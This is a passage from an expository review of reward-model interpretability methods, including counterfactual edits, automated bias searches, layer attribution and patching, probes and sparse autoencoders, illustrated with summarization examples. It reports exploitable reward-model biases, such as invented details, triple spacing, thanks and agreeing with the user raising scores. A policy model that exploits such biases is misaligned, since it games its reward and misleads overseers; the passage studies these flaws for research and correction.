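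Unlike averaging score changes, counting reversals can make an attribute seem unimportant just because the two answers' scores were far apart. A rewrite that lowers the better answer's score by 0.5 reverses the choice if the original gap was 0.3 but not if it was 1.0. The method also uses single rewrites, so a rewriter that tidies the text would make it easier to promote the worse answer and harder to demote the better one.

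This approach could show whether a reward model scored one summary above another because of its coverage. Suppose the model scores summary A of the flea post above summary B. A researcher could replace A's mention of the wish not to harm the dogs with an unimportant detail of the same length from the post. If B then scored higher, that mention had decided the original choice. Word count could not explain the reversal, because A's length had not changed.

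### Scoring every one-word answer

All these tests start from a property that somebody already suspects of affecting the score. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) instead reports scores for every possible one-token answer to a prompt, which is practical because a reward model can score texts quickly. The main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two others asked for the best thing and the worst thing. The researchers tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top 20 of the RewardBench leaderboard. Each model's vocabulary holds about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including word fragments, computer code and emoji.

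Two models from the same developer ranked the tokens very differently. Versions of "love", "wonder" and "hope" scored near the top for one, while "freedom" came first for the other. The first model's lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence, and the second's were mostly fragments of code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words are overrepresented in rejected, unsafe answers in the training data.

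With emotional tone held constant, more common words also scored significantly higher in the scan in five of the ten models for the "greatest" prompt, two for "best" and eight for "worst". Christian and colleagues take this as a sign that patterns learned in pretraining carry over into the reward. That would fit the labeler's edit, where changing "losing a good friend" to "losing a good phone" lowered the score, but the edit was to a single summary and the scanned models are chat models.

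The prompts asked for opinions, not summaries, and each response was a single token. A word that scores well alone may score badly in a sentence, and TL;DR models never trained on one-word summaries. A test closer to summarization would keep the post and the rest of the summary fixed and try every token in one position, such as the word after "losing a good". If common words scored highest there whatever the post described, that would support the explanation from pretraining.

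The low scores for minority groups are harder to check in summaries, though they matter because so many TL;DR posts concern partners. Changing "girlfriend" to "boyfriend" in the summary alone could make it inaccurate. Changing it in the post as well gives two different posts, whose scores aren't comparable. One way around this is to use two summaries of the post, A, which mentions the partner's gender, and B, which does not. The researcher makes the change wherever the word occurs, which gives x′ and A′, and computes

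[ r(x′, A′) − r(x′, B) ] − [ r(x, A) − r(x, B) ].

Each bracket compares summaries of one post, so the constants cancel. Any remaining difference should come from the swapped word, as long as the rest of the post makes equal sense with either word.

### Programs that propose their own hypotheses

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) automate both guessing what a reward model rewards and testing those guesses. A language model reads several answers to a question with their scores and suggests properties that seem to go with high scores. For each property, another model rewrites the same original answer twice, once with the property and once without it, which should cancel some side effects of rewriting. The program keeps properties that raise the reward but make a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, less favorable to the answer. A language model then suggests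 variations on those properties, and the cycle repeats. For the final tests, the researchers used rewriting models from three companies, so that one model's habits would be less likely to produce the result.

The search was run on Skywork-V2-8B, which was then first on RewardBench 2, with questions on 20 topics. It produced 17 candidate biases in seven topics, and 10 of them held up on new questions. The strangest was a preference for triple spaces between words, which a researcher would be unlikely to think of testing. The search had begun with minor spelling errors, which lowered the score by 0.40 on average, then tried repeated words (−0.76), extra spacing (+0.91) and triple spaces (+0.41). The judge almost always chose the normally spaced version.

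A finding about made-up events matters more for summaries. When questions asked about such events, the search found that a quotation attributed to an official raised the answer's score. Wang and colleagues then tested plausible invented details more broadly and found that they raised the score by 2.52 points on average, which means a 93% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula. The judge preferred the answers with invented details only 15.6% of the time.

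The search also misses any bias that the judge shares with the reward model. Biases can depend on the topic, too. Of seven kinds of formatting, the model favored only bold text on a broad mix of questions, but it also favored lists on how-to questions. A search on TL;DR should therefore treat relationship posts and embarrassing stories separately.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why one answer scored higher than another. The model first learns to imitate explanations by GPT-4o. The researchers then test each of its explanations by adding the property it names to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If both edits move the score in the expected direction, the explanation becomes a preferred example in further training. Requiring both guards against a rewriter that raises every score by tidying the text, because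 it would fail the removal test.

For one reward model, the best version's explanations passed both tests 48.4% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o's and 21.1% for Jiang and colleagues' attributes. Training and evaluation used rewriters from the same company, so the explainer may have partly learned which descriptions those rewriters turn into high-scoring text.

Using 50 pairs of answers scored by another model, He and colleagues identified six suspected biases, including padding, polished wording and overly assertive wording. They wrote these faults into rejected answers and fine-tuned the reward model on the resulting pairs. Its accuracy on a benchmark of tricks for raising rewards rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, but fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting the biases accounted for only a small part of the gain.

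Neither search examined summaries separately, and some of the behaviors counted as biases would not be biases in a summary. For example, the list from He and colleagues includes restating the user's context, which a summary should do. To run such a search on TL;DR, researchers would have to give the judge the post and keep the rewrites within the usual length limits. The result for invented details needs a further control because adding a detail also adds words. Researchers could add an invented detail to one copy of a summary and an equally long, true detail from the post to another. If the two copies scored about the same, the reward model would be rewarding added detail without checking it against the post.

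## Tracing the score through the network

The tests so far compare or change texts and measure only the resulting score. Researchers who have a reward model's weights can also trace the computation that produces the score, to find which parts of the network raise it and which words of a summary it depends on.

In one respect, this is easier for a reward model than for a model that writes text. A text generator produces a number for every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, and the researcher has to decide which of those numbers to explain. A reward model produces a single number, and its last step is simple. Write h for the network's final internal state at the last token, which is a list of several thousand numbers. The output layer multiplies each of them by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

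r(x, y) = w · h + b.

The weights w form the reward direction, and b is a constant. A property of the summary can affect the score only by changing h along this direction.

### Dividing the score among the layers

Reward models are transformers, which build up h by addition. The network starts with an embedding, a list of numbers that depends only on the token. Each layer then has two parts. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block processes each token's state separately. Both parts read the current state and add their output to it. In a model with 32 layers, the final state at the last token is therefore the sum of 65 terms,

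h = e + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(32) + m(32),

where e is the embedding and a(k) and m(k) are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks in layer k. Multiplying both sides by w gives

r = w · e + Σ [ w · a(k) + w · m(k) ] + b.

Each term is the number of points, positive or negative, that one part adds to the score. This is a form of attribution, because it divides up the score without changing anything in the network. Subtracting one set of terms from another compares two summaries of the same post. The constant b cancels, and so does w · e if both inputs end with the same marker, leaving 64 contributions that add up to the gap between the scores.

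Most current models complicate this by rescaling the final state before the output layer. Llama-family models divide h by its overall size, s, and multiply each number by a fixed weight, which we can merge into w. The terms still add up exactly to the score if each is also divided by s. But s depends on the whole state, so a part can also affect the score by changing s, which its own term doesn't show.

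### A part that relays what another part found

Attribution identifies the parts that write along the reward direction, but not where their information came from. Patching tests what the score depends on. The researcher runs the network on summaries A and B and saves the output of every part. They then run it on A again, but replace one part's output with its output for B and let all later parts respond. If the score changes, it depended on how that part responded to the differences between A and B.

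A toy network shows how the two methods can disagree. Its state is two numbers, u and v, and the score is v. An early part counts the key points the summary covers and writes the count into u. A later part, the relay, copies u into v. A backup part then adds u − v to v, which changes nothing unless the relay failed to copy u correctly. Summary A covers four points and summary B covers two, so they score 4 and 2.

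| Part | Output for A | Output for B | Attribution of the 2-point gap | Fall in A's score when patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | 4 (into u) | 2 (into u) | 0 | 2 |
| Relay | 4 (into v) | 2 (into v) | 2 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 (into v) | 0 (into v) | 0 | 0 |

Attribution gives the counter no credit because the counter never writes to v. Patching the counter lowers the score by 2, because the relay then copies the wrong count. Patching the relay has no effect, because the backup reads u, which is still 4, and restores the missing points. Without the backup, patching the relay would also lower the score by 2, and attribution and patching would give different results only for the counter.

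### Attribution and patching in two chat reward models

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a preprint that presents a software library for this kind of analysis, applied both methods to two reward models for chat. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B has a single reward direction. ArmoRM, which also has 8 billion parameters, computes 19 scores for different qualities and then combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. The analysis used about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench in four categories (helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity) and did not look at summaries in particular.

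For each pair, Nadaf projected the state after every layer onto the reward direction and recorded the depth at which the gap between the two answers first reached half its final size. On Skywork, this happened on average 90% to 93% of the way through the network, or around layer 29 of 32. On ArmoRM, the average depths ranged from 64% to 78%, and the depth varied much more from pair to pair. Nadaf left the final rescaling out of these projections but reports that including it made little difference to the depths.

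A network can compute which answer is better before the gap appears. In the toy network, the count exists after the first part has run, but a projection onto the reward direction shows no gap until the relay copies the count. The ArmoRM figures are also harder to interpret because that model has no single reward direction. Nadaf used the plain average of its 19 weight vectors, which isn't how the model combines them.

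Attribution gave most of the credit to the end of the network. The last feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness, on both models. On Skywork, mostly the same ten parts contributed most in every category. This result is therefore little help in finding out which properties the model rewards, since the same late blocks seem to contribute most to the score whether the answers differ in safety or in correctness.

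Nadaf then patched all 64 parts, replacing each part's activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the rejected one. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of a part's attribution and the size of its patching effect. A value of 1 would mean both methods rank the parts in the same order, and 0 would mean the rankings are unrelated.

| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
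| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Nadaf concludes that attribution does not predict which parts matter causally. But each correlation comes from a single preference pair, the first in its category. Using 64 parts makes the correlation reasonably precise for that pair but doesn't show how much it would vary across pairs. Nadaf acknowledges this and treats the individual correlations as point estimates.

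Another reason for doubt is that, for the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three feed-forward blocks had the largest attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points, starting from the last) but almost no effect when patched. Nadaf's explanation is that other paths through the network compensate, as the backup does in the toy network. That can't be true of the last block, because only the rescaling and the output layer come after it. Replacing its output at the last token should change the score by roughly its attribution.

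How the library aligns the two texts may explain the missing effect. It copies activity position by position, up to the length of the shorter text. If the rejected answer is shorter, the last token of the preferred answer keeps its original activity. Patching the last feed-forward block then changes only earlier tokens, and no later attention block can carry those changes to the last token, which determines the score. The effect would be exactly zero, however much the block contributes. If the rejected answer is longer, the last token receives activity from a token in the middle of that answer.

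The same alignment could exaggerate the effects of early layers. Patching the first feed-forward block changed the score by 30.31 points, although the average gap between two answers in this category was 6.4. Early layers mostly process individual words, and two different answers rarely have the same word in the same position, so the patched network was probably processing a mix of both texts. Nadaf warns that patching can produce internal states that never occur normally. The library has a check for this, but the paper doesn't report its results.

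The toy network proves that attribution and patching can disagree. How much they disagree in real reward models is still unclear, and edited summaries would be a good way to find out. When a labeler changed "losing a good friend" to "losing a good phone", every other word kept its place, so copying activity by position would match each of those words with itself. An edit that changes a summary's length moves every word after it, so patching by position is poorly suited to testing whether these models reward length, the question that has come up most often about them.

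### Directions for named concepts

Identifying the layers that write the score doesn't show which property of the text led to it, so Nadaf looked for directions in the network's internal state that correspond to six concepts, such as formality. For each concept, the library takes pairs of texts in which only one text shows the concept, subtracts the network's internal states for the two texts, and averages the differences. Scaling the average to length 1 gives the concept direction v. Its alignment with reward is the cosine of the angle between v and w, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

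To test causation, Nadaf added multiples of v to the internal state and measured how much the score rose per unit added. In this table for Skywork, the last column is that slope divided by the alignment.

| Concept | Alignment | Slope | Slope ÷ alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
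| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The ratio is almost constant, and the appendix suggests why. By default, the library extracts the direction at the final layer and adds it back at the same layer. Leaving aside the rescaling, adding αv there changes the score by

w · (h + αv) − w · h = α (w · v) = α × |w| × alignment,

where |w| is the length of w. The slope has to equal the alignment times a constant, and a plot of the score against α has to be a straight line, even for a direction chosen at random. Nadaf takes the straight lines as a strong sign that the network represents these concepts linearly. If the experiment used the default layer, they show no such thing, and the slopes are not independent evidence. Adding the direction at an earlier layer would be a real test, because later layers could then strengthen it, ignore it or cancel it.

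On ArmoRM, the ratio varies by a factor of two, as expected if the averaged direction differs from the one the model uses for a given prompt. Such a difference could also explain why ArmoRM's alignments are so small, at most 0.08.

The alignments can also be read more simply, as differences in score. Since v is an average difference between final states, w · v is proportional to the average difference in score between the two texts in each pair, again leaving aside the rescaling. A positive alignment for verbosity means only that the verbose texts in the sample scored higher on average than their counterparts. As with the earlier correlations, anything else that differed between the texts could have caused the higher scores.

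Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet both align positively with reward. If each set of pairs had contrasted confident text with hedged text, one alignment would have been positive and the other negative. The two sets must therefore differ in something besides how sure the texts sound. Perhaps the text written to show a concept was usually written more carefully than the text it was paired with, which would help explain why all six alignments are positive.

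Nadaf also ran small tests of length and tone by scoring pairs directly. On three pairs with the same content at different lengths, Skywork on average scored the longer version lower, although its verbosity direction aligns positively with reward. The average difference was 1.13 times the standard deviation across pairs, which could easily be chance with only three pairs. The two results may also measure different things, since text written to be verbose can contain more detail. On two other pairs, the model scored confident answers lower than hedged ones, which again conflicts with the sign of the concept direction. Neither result is strong evidence of how the model treats length or confidence in general.

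### Dividing the score among the words

The division by layers covers only the state at the last token, so it doesn't show which words of the summary mattered. Researchers have developed ways to divide the score among words, mostly for use in training policies. A policy normally gets its reward only when the summary is complete, and it might learn faster if it got part of the reward after each word.

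*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the score r(x, y) among the output tokens using the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much an attention block takes from each earlier token. The method averages the last layer's weights at the final token over the attention heads and rescales them to add up to 1 over the output. A token with weight α(i) receives α(i) · r(x, y).

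Dividing the reward by attention weights made little difference on the TL;DR dataset with a 6-billion-parameter model. The average reward during training was 9.18 (±0.17) with attention weights, 9.03 (±0.15) when every token received an equal share, and 9.03 (±0.13) when the whole reward came at the end. The gains were larger when the task was to write positive film reviews. Chan and colleagues point out that attention weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign, and a false statement gets credit whenever the summary scores above zero.

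*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The calculation starts with an empty summary, adds the phrases one at a time, and records how much each one changes the score. A phrase's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. Whatever the order, each phrase goes in its original place, with blanks for the phrases still missing.

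An invented summary of the flea post has two phrases, one saying that only Comfortis works and the other that it may be harming the dogs. The Comfortis phrase alone scores 1.0, the harm phrase alone scores 0.4, and both together score 2.0. If the Comfortis phrase is added first, each phrase adds 1.0. If the harm phrase is added first, it adds 0.4 and the Comfortis phrase then adds 1.6. The averages are 1.3 for the Comfortis phrase and 0.7 for the harm phrase, which add up to the full score. With different numbers, a phrase's average could be negative.

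A 40-token summary has about a trillion subsets of tokens, far too many to score, so Cao and colleagues group words into grammatical phrases and consider only some combinations of them. On TL;DR, with 1-billion-parameter models, their policy reached an average reward of 4.35, compared with 1.68 when the reward was split equally and 1.60 when it was given all at the end. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, their policy's summaries won 61.2% of comparisons against the policy trained with a single final reward and 60.3% against one trained with attention weights.

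These results show that the Shapley values helped training, but not that they identify the words the reward model responded to. Both papers prove that their way of spreading the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, because the total for each summary stays the same. A division unrelated to how the reward model computed the score could still make training faster or steadier, and Chan and colleagues found that even equal shares helped when outputs were long. *RED* (2024), which spreads rewards over tokens in another way and includes summarization among its tasks, also compares methods by their effect on training, using average rewards and win rates.

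An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model responds to, and testing this requires changing the words. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), a study of text generators, describes a deletion test that removes tokens in order of attribution, highest first. If the attribution is faithful, removing the highest-ranked tokens should change the output most. Neither Chan and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues report such a test for their reward models.

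A deletion test also has a weakness, because a summary with missing words is unlike anything in the training pairs. Shapley values share this weakness, since computing them requires scoring summaries with blanks. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the reward model can score incomplete text sensibly. They suggest that the policy would ideally fill the gaps, but they used blanks for practical reasons. Replacing words with plausible alternatives would be a fairer check on both methods, since the reward model would always score a complete summary.

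*ShapE-GRPO* (2026) objects that Shapley values don't suit the words of a single response, because reordering words changes their meaning. Cao and colleagues never reorder the phrases, so this objection matters less than a related problem. If a summary says that the writer "no longer likes" a girl, the error lies in how "no longer" combines with "likes", which separate values for the two can't capture.

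The undetermined constant for each post also affects these divisions. Suppose a second reward model scores every summary of the flea post 4 points lower than the first. The two phrases now score −3.0 and −3.6 alone and −2.0 together. Because Cao and colleagues define the value of an empty summary as zero, the Shapley values become −0.7 and −1.3. Both phrases now appear to lower the score, although the difference between them is still 0.6. Using the reward model's actual score for an empty summary as the starting point would remove the problem. The constant affects attention shares more severely. When the total is negative, the word with the most attention gets the largest penalty, which reverses the ranking of the words.

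Attention weights from the last layer can also assign credit to a relay. In a film review that Cao and colleagues show, most of the attention-based reward went to the final full stop and almost none to important earlier words. By the last layer, the network's state at the full stop may contain information from the whole sentence, just as the toy network's relay passes on the count, so a high weight there doesn't mean that the punctuation raised the score.

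### Properties that a probe can read

Another way to look for a property inside the network is to train a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the internal state. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark of such probes for reward models trained on chat. It covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each probe reads the same final state h as the output layer but has its own weights, which the researchers train on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labeled answers while keeping the reward model fixed.

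In the easier version, with two labels per property, the best of the listed models averaged 79.6% accuracy over the six probes. For complexity, five reward models with different designs and between 2 and 8 billion parameters all reached exactly 90.9%. That would happen if 90.9% of the test answers had the same label and the probes always predicted it. Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how well always guessing the most common label would do.

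Even a perfect probe would not show that a property affects the score. The final state of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 numbers, but the score depends on only one direction in that space. Suppose an extra part of the toy network wrote the summary's length into a third number, t, that no other part used. A probe could read the length from t without error, but the score would still be v, so changing t would not affect it. Pretraining teaches the network to represent many properties of text, and training on preferences puts little pressure on it to erase those that don't affect the score. A probe on a TL;DR reward model could probably read both length and coverage from h, whichever of them the model rewards.

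Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models, using two base models and between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs, and then trained a policy on each. For all six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8. But reward models trained on more data or built on a larger base model should improve in many ways at once, so these correlations don't establish that the score depends on any particular property.

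They also try to identify which properties the model relies on to score a single answer. They group answers with known labels into clusters and measure the distance from a new answer's state h to the center of each cluster. They take a short distance to a harmlessness cluster to mean that the score relies more on whether the answer is harmful. For example, a refusal to explain how to make a pipe bomb lies close to the harmlessness clusters. But this distance shows only that the answer's internal state resembles those of other answers in the harmlessness data. To show reliance, the researchers would have to change how harmful the answer is, or the part of its internal state that reflects this, and see the score change.

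The distances may still help identify answers with unreliable scores. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy and discarded samples that were far from every cluster, its win rate against the original policy was 62.5%, as judged by GPT-4. The win rate was about 57% when they discarded no samples and 54.3% when they discarded the same number at random, but each figure comes from a single training run.

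## Sparse autoencoders and named features

Unlike probes, which can find only the properties that a researcher has labeled, sparse autoencoders learn features without labels. A language model can then describe each feature in words. Movva and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the text of preference pairs. Applied to a reward model's internal states, they might show which properties raise the score, including some that nobody thought to test. So far, researchers have tried this on reward models for chat and reasoning.

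### Training a dictionary and describing its features

Let x be the network's internal state at one token. The autoencoder has an encoder, which computes an activation z(i) for every feature in the dictionary, and a decoder, which rebuilds x from those activations. In the version that Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, use,

z = TopK( E (x − c) ) and x̂ = c + Σ z(i) · d(i).

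E is a matrix of learned weights, c is a learned offset, and d(i) is the direction of feature i, a list of numbers as long as x. TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts E, c and the directions to minimize the squared distance between x and x̂. For a state of 4,096 numbers, their settings give a dictionary of 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. Other designs replace TopK with a penalty on the sum of the activations.

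Since only a few features can be active at a time, training favors directions that are useful for many texts. Readers can often recognize what the texts have in common, though the loss doesn't require this. To describe a feature, researchers run the network on a large collection of texts, pick the passages where the feature is most active, and ask a language model what they share. The description is a guess about when the feature is active, based on a few strong examples. It doesn't cover what the rest of the network does with the feature.

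### From a feature's activation to its effect on the score

If the autoencoder reads the final state h, the output layer's weights w give each feature's contribution directly. Write e for the reconstruction error, the part of h that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Then

h = c + Σ z(i) · d(i) + e,

and multiplying by w gives

r = Σ z(i) · [ w · d(i) ] + w · e + constant.

Each feature contributes its activation times w · d(i) to the score, where w · d(i) measures how far the feature's direction points along the reward direction. Like the division of the score among layers, this ignores any rescaling of the final state.

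In an invented example, a reward model scores the two summaries of the flea post, and only three features are active.

| | w · d | Activation, A | Activation, B | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Harm to an animal" | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| "Request for information" | 0.4 | 0 | 2 | −0.8 |
| "Product name" | 0.1 | 4 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Reconstruction error | | | | 0.7 |
| Total | | | | 1.5 |

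A scores 1.5 points higher than B, but the features account for only 0.8 points of the difference. The other 0.7 points come from the difference in w · e between the two summaries, which no feature description covers. Errors like this can occur even when the autoencoder rebuilds the state well overall, because training penalizes errors equally in every direction while the score depends on only one. If that direction carries 2% of the variation in h, an autoencoder that captures 98% of the variation could still miss everything that affects the score.

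The formula doesn't work for earlier layers, because the layers after them can combine features in ways that a sum can't represent. Suppose a later layer adds one point only when a summary both names a product and mentions harm. Removing either feature lowers the score by one point, so the separate effects add up to two points, but removing both features also lowers the score by only one. Researchers therefore have to intervene at earlier layers, as they do in patching. They subtract z(i) · d(i) from the state, run the later layers on the result, and measure the change in the score. To avoid doing this for every feature, they can first estimate each effect from the slope of the score with respect to the state.

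### The features of an open chat reward model

In the LessWrong forum post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs (2024) applied this method to an open reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Jannik Brinkmann trained an autoencoder with about 32,000 features for each of six layers. Riggs used slopes to shortlist 300 features, then removed them one at a time and measured the change in score. He searched only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, out of about 155,000, so he may have missed features that matter in closer comparisons.

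Some features, active on "I don't know", repeated text and parts of web addresses, lowered the score. Others raised it, including features for an exchange of thanks and for admitting that the user is right. Riggs mentions that many more features seemed to track helpfulness, such as staying on topic and using correct grammar, but the post is mostly about the odd ones.

He checked the descriptions by writing new answers. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. Having the assistant say that it was wrong and the user was right also raised the score, both for this question and for questions about Mark Twain, whales and planets. An answer with an invented web address scored lower than one with an irrelevant fact about Paris.

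Removing the features usually eliminated only part of these differences. Removing four features for thanks lowered the score a lot, but brought it down to the level of the plain answer in only two of the edited versions. Removing three features for admitting a mistake also left a gap, as did removing the five strongest features for web addresses. For repeated text, removing two features together brought three of four test answers roughly level, but in a wider test with five questions a gap remained even after Riggs removed several more. He also found features for film titles and famous names that he could not use to design edits with the expected effect.

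The missing part could lie in the reconstruction error, in several features that each capture part of one property, or in other changes the edits made, such as extra punctuation. The autoencoders for later layers also reconstructed the state less accurately, and their features were harder to interpret. If this is common, autoencoders may work worst on the final state, where the exact formula applies.

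The edited answers may also have been too unusual to show how the model scores ordinary ones. Riggs believes the assistant never says "Thank you. No problem!" in the training conversations. A high score for such text may be close to arbitrary, as with the doubled titles in the TL;DR tests.

### Could one find the same things by reading?

A commenter on the post objected that the method might be unnecessary, because someone could instead read high-scoring answers, notice that they often contain thanks, add thanks to other answers and see whether their scores rise. The commenter believed that AI companies already work this way and have found strong biases, including the bias toward length.

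Another reader's counts from the training data give the objection some support. In 1,139 pairs, only one of the two answers contained a web address, and people rejected that answer 83% of the time. When only one answer contained "I don't know", they rejected it 58% of the time. A simple text search therefore points to two of the features Riggs found and the direction of their effects.

Riggs replied that features can also isolate an effect. Someone who shortens an answer to test for length may delete a full stop that the model rewards. Comparing the active features before and after the edit could reveal this, which would be valuable for any test that edits text. But the reply supports using features to check edits more than using them to find properties. Riggs expected his method to beat careful reading but did not compare the two. The automated search that discovered a preference for triple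 spaces needed no access to the network's internals.

### A reward with a known answer

Nobody knows everything a trained reward model rewards, so it is hard to tell whether an autoencoder has found the right features. One experiment avoided this problem by using a known reward. The researchers took a list of words that people had rated from −4 (very negative) to 4 (very positive) and defined a text's reward as the sum of its words' ratings, scaled and capped. They then used film reviews to train small language models to increase this reward.

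They then trained two autoencoders of different sizes on each language model, kept the 30 features that matched best between the two, and had GPT-4 describe them. To measure how well the features reflected the planted reward, they added up the ratings of the words in the descriptions, ignoring plus and minus signs.

| Model size | Before training on the reward | After |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 58.1 | 90.9 |
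| 160 million | 43.4 | 68.1 |
| 410 million | 58.5 | 80.6 |

All three totals rose, but models that had not been trained on the reward already reached 64% to 73% of the later totals. Their totals were probably this high because the texts were film reviews, which tend to produce descriptions with many words for liking and disliking. The measure also ignores signs, so it doesn't show whether a feature goes with higher or lower reward. And the autoencoders were applied to the policies, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would recover a known rule from a reward model.

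A researcher could run a closer test by labeling pairs of summaries with a known rule, such as always preferring the one that names more people from the post. They could then train a reward model on those labels and check whether the features with the largest effects match the rule.

### Building the score from features

Zhang and colleagues avoid the reconstruction error by building a reward model around the dictionary. They call it SARM. They first train an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using only the last token of each of 50 million text sequences. They then discard all later layers and the decoder, and define the score as

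r = Σ z(i) · w(i),

where w(i) is a learned weight for feature i. They train the weights and the earlier layers on about 80,000 chat preference pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, while keeping the encoder fixed. At most 192 terms, in the largest version, make up the whole score.

That version, with 4.3 billion parameters, averaged 73.6 on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary 7.5-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork. About 1.3 points of the 1.8-point lead come from one of the benchmark's six parts, on questions with several correct answers, and SARM did slightly worse on factuality and safety. Its average fell to 68.4 when a randomly initialized encoder replaced the pretrained one. Pretraining the dictionary therefore improved accuracy, but this doesn't show that the feature descriptions are correct.

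GPT-4o wrote the feature descriptions from passages in another benchmark. A feature described as being about harmful actions and advice has a weight of −0.00088, and one described as being about ethical considerations has a weight of +0.00071. But one of the three sample passages for the ethics feature is a stock closing line that invites further questions, so the feature may partly track polite endings, which are much less desirable to reward than ethical considerations.

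To test whether they could control the score, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safe answers by a constant. Scores for the preferred answers to safety questions rose, while the scores of all other answers, taken together, hardly moved. Under the formula, a new weight changes the score only where the feature is active, so the experiment mainly shows which answers activate it. The comparison group also mixed rejected answers to safety questions with answers on every other topic, so its overall distribution might have looked much the same even if the scores of those rejected answers had risen too.

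SARM lets researchers explain its own scores exactly, but not those of an existing reward model. A SARM trained on TL;DR pairs would be a new model and might reward different things from the one OpenAI trained.

### Switching off features for formatting

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changes existing reward models without retraining them. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers with Markdown (symbols that mark headings, lists and bold text) and then removed only the symbols. The researchers compared each dictionary feature's average activation on the two versions. They favored features that were much more active with Markdown, by an amount that varied little between pairs, and took the top ten across the first ten layers. When the reward model scores an answer, the method sets these features to zero and passes the rebuilt state to the next layer.

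They tested six chat reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with incorrect ones and varies their style. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, the incorrect answer does in hard pairs, and both have the same style in normal pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last three rows are for Tulu, one of the six models.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
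|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of six models, before | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 69.5 |
| Mean of six models, after | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 | 69.9 |
| Tulu, before | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 | 66.5 |
| Tulu, its own features removed | 86.4 | 73.6 | 44.2 | 68.1 |
| Tulu, features found in Skywork's model removed | 54.2 | 63.4 | 62.3 | 60.0 |

Accuracy rises on hard pairs and falls on easy ones, as expected if the model had been relying on style. Overall accuracy barely changes. The gap between easy and hard pairs shrinks from 41.9 points to 29.5, so about 70% of it remains. Some of the remaining gap is expected because the styles in RM-Bench also differ in length and detail.

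The last row shows what went wrong when Sun and colleagues took the features they had found in Skywork's reward model and removed them from Tulu, which has the same architecture. Tulu then did better on hard pairs than on easy ones, which means it now tended to favor the plainer answer, and it lost ten points on pairs with matching styles. Judged only on the hard pairs, this would have been the best result of all.

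Replacing the state with a rebuilt version also introduces reconstruction error. In the first ten layers, this error alone shifted scores by an average of 0.65 to 1.14 points. Sun and colleagues report those shifts but not the models' accuracy with rebuilt states and all features kept, so rebuilding could account for some of the changes in the table. Subtracting only the unwanted features' contribution from the original state would leave the rest of it unchanged.

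The same procedure worked for politeness in a small test on 200 pairs about mathematics and code. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to the incorrect answers lowered the accuracy of Skywork's model from 65.5% to 61.0%, and removing politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

### Editing the reward direction

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the output weights w and leaves the internal states alone. It names seven attributes in advance, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy (flattering the user or giving in to the user's opinion). It then trains a kind of sparse autoencoder on the differences between the final states of preferred and rejected answers. For each attribute, extra terms in the loss push one assigned feature to track it. The length feature, for example, has to track differences in word count and move in the right direction when a rewrite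 lengthens or shortens an answer.

For each attribute, the method computes C, the covariance between the final state and the feature's activation over many answers. This is a direction in which the state tends to move when the attribute increases. The new weights are

w′ = w − λ · [ (w · C) / (C · C) ] · C.

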